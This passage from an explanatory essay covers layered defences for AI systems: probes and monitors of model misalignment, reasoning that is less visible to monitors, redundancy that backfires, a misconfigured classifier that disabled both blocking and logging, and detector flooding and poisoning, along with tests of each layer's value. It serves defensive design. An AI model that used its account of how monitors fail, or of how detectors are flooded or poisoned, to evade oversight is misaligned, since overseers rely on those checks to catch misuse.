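OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives a similar reason for using layers, stating that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely impeding people who defend computers. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company monitors its own models for unwanted behaviour using probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. Establishing how much each layer contributes requires tests with and without it, not just a list of layers.

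Monitors that read internal activity may become more valuable as other monitors get worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor of written reasoning to find. Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still add a lot to other defences if they catch problems that never appear in the text. The evidence for estimating how much they add is thin. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

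### Redundancy that backfires

An extra layer can also make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could reduce security in three ways. In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several safeguards. In social shirking, people take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected.

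A guard who secretly works for an attacker is one possible common cause of failure. Suppose a site has a 10% chance of an outside attack each year, each guard independently has a 70% chance of stopping it, and each has a 1% chance of being an insider who can defeat the whole site.

| Guards | Outside attack succeeds | At least one insider | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
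| 3 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Two guards are safest, and four are no better than one. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Like the table, the simulation shows that a mechanism could reduce security, but not how often it does so at real sites.

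A detector that can only stop actions is less dangerous than a guard, because an attacker who takes control of it can cause false alarms or switch it off but can't override the other safeguards. This no longer holds if the detector's approval lets an input skip another check, or if the detector shares passwords, software or settings with the other safeguards.

Anthropic had a failure of this last kind. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a classifier for biological risks never ran on the system that collected feedback from contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Blocking and logging looked like separate safeguards, but one setting, meant for internal testing, turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the log entries that would have sent them to a human reviewer. The system handled 133 million conversations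 with about 50,000 people. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with another model, and staff reviewed 62 flagged ones that weren't part of authorised testing. They found no misuse that gave an attacker usable help. This search was possible because storing the conversations didn't depend on the same setting.

Adding a detector can make a system easier for a skilled attacker to defeat if the team relaxes its other safeguards in response. Suppose the detector misses 10% of ordinary attacks, and the team relaxes its other safeguard so that it misses 15% instead of 5%. If the misses are independent, only 1.5% of ordinary attacks get past both, so tests with such attacks would show an improvement. But an attacker who can always evade the detector now succeeds 15% of the time instead of 5%.

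Flooding and poisoning can also make a system less safe than it would be with no detector. Reviewers can check only a limited number of alarms, so a flood of them from the detector can hide a real alarm from another layer if the same people handle both. Poisoning makes the detector miss more, but it leaves the system worse off than having no detector only if other safeguards rely on the detector's output or operators keep trusting it.

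### Testing whether the layer helps

To find out whether the detector uses a signal that the other layers lack, a designer can switch it off, collect attacks that get past everything else, and switch it back on. The detector's marginal value depends on the share of these attacks that it catches. If it catches none of 30 independent attacks, its true catch rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 10%. When the other layers are strong, few attacks get past them, so it is hard to collect enough for the test. In that case the designer can attack weakened versions of those layers, although the results may not carry over to the full system.

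The process that updates the detector needs its own test. Testers can gradually add poisoned data to a copy of the system, using the share of the data that a real attacker could control (which may be all of it), and check whether the retrained detector still flags a fixed set of dangerous inputs. The people who can change the detector's training data or settings should not also be able to change all the other layers.

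The number of alarms must stay manageable during an attack as well as on an average day. The designer can hide a few real alarms in a simulated flood of false ones and measure how many the staff find and how quickly. If the staff miss alarms from other layers that they would normally have caught, those misses count against the detector.

Testers should also trigger the detector at the worst moments, such as when a car is in fast traffic, and check that the response is safe. They should also check what happens when the detector stops working and raises no alarms. Sending a harmless test input that should always raise an alarm through the whole system each day could have revealed Anthropic's disabled classifier within a day instead of about a year.

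Finally, the whole system needs testing with adaptive attacks, in which one attacker can target every layer at once. The designer can run the same test with and without the detector, at the same total false-alarm rate, and compare how long attackers take and how much harm a successful attack does. Each test should use the settings that operators really choose in that case, so that the comparison includes any relaxation of the other safeguards. These tests need many attempts, because attackers may find only one or two flaws in a strong system. Automation may help with this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of building an automated search for jailbreaks that at least matches the combined findings of its paid outside testers. A designer could rerun such a search whenever any layer changes.
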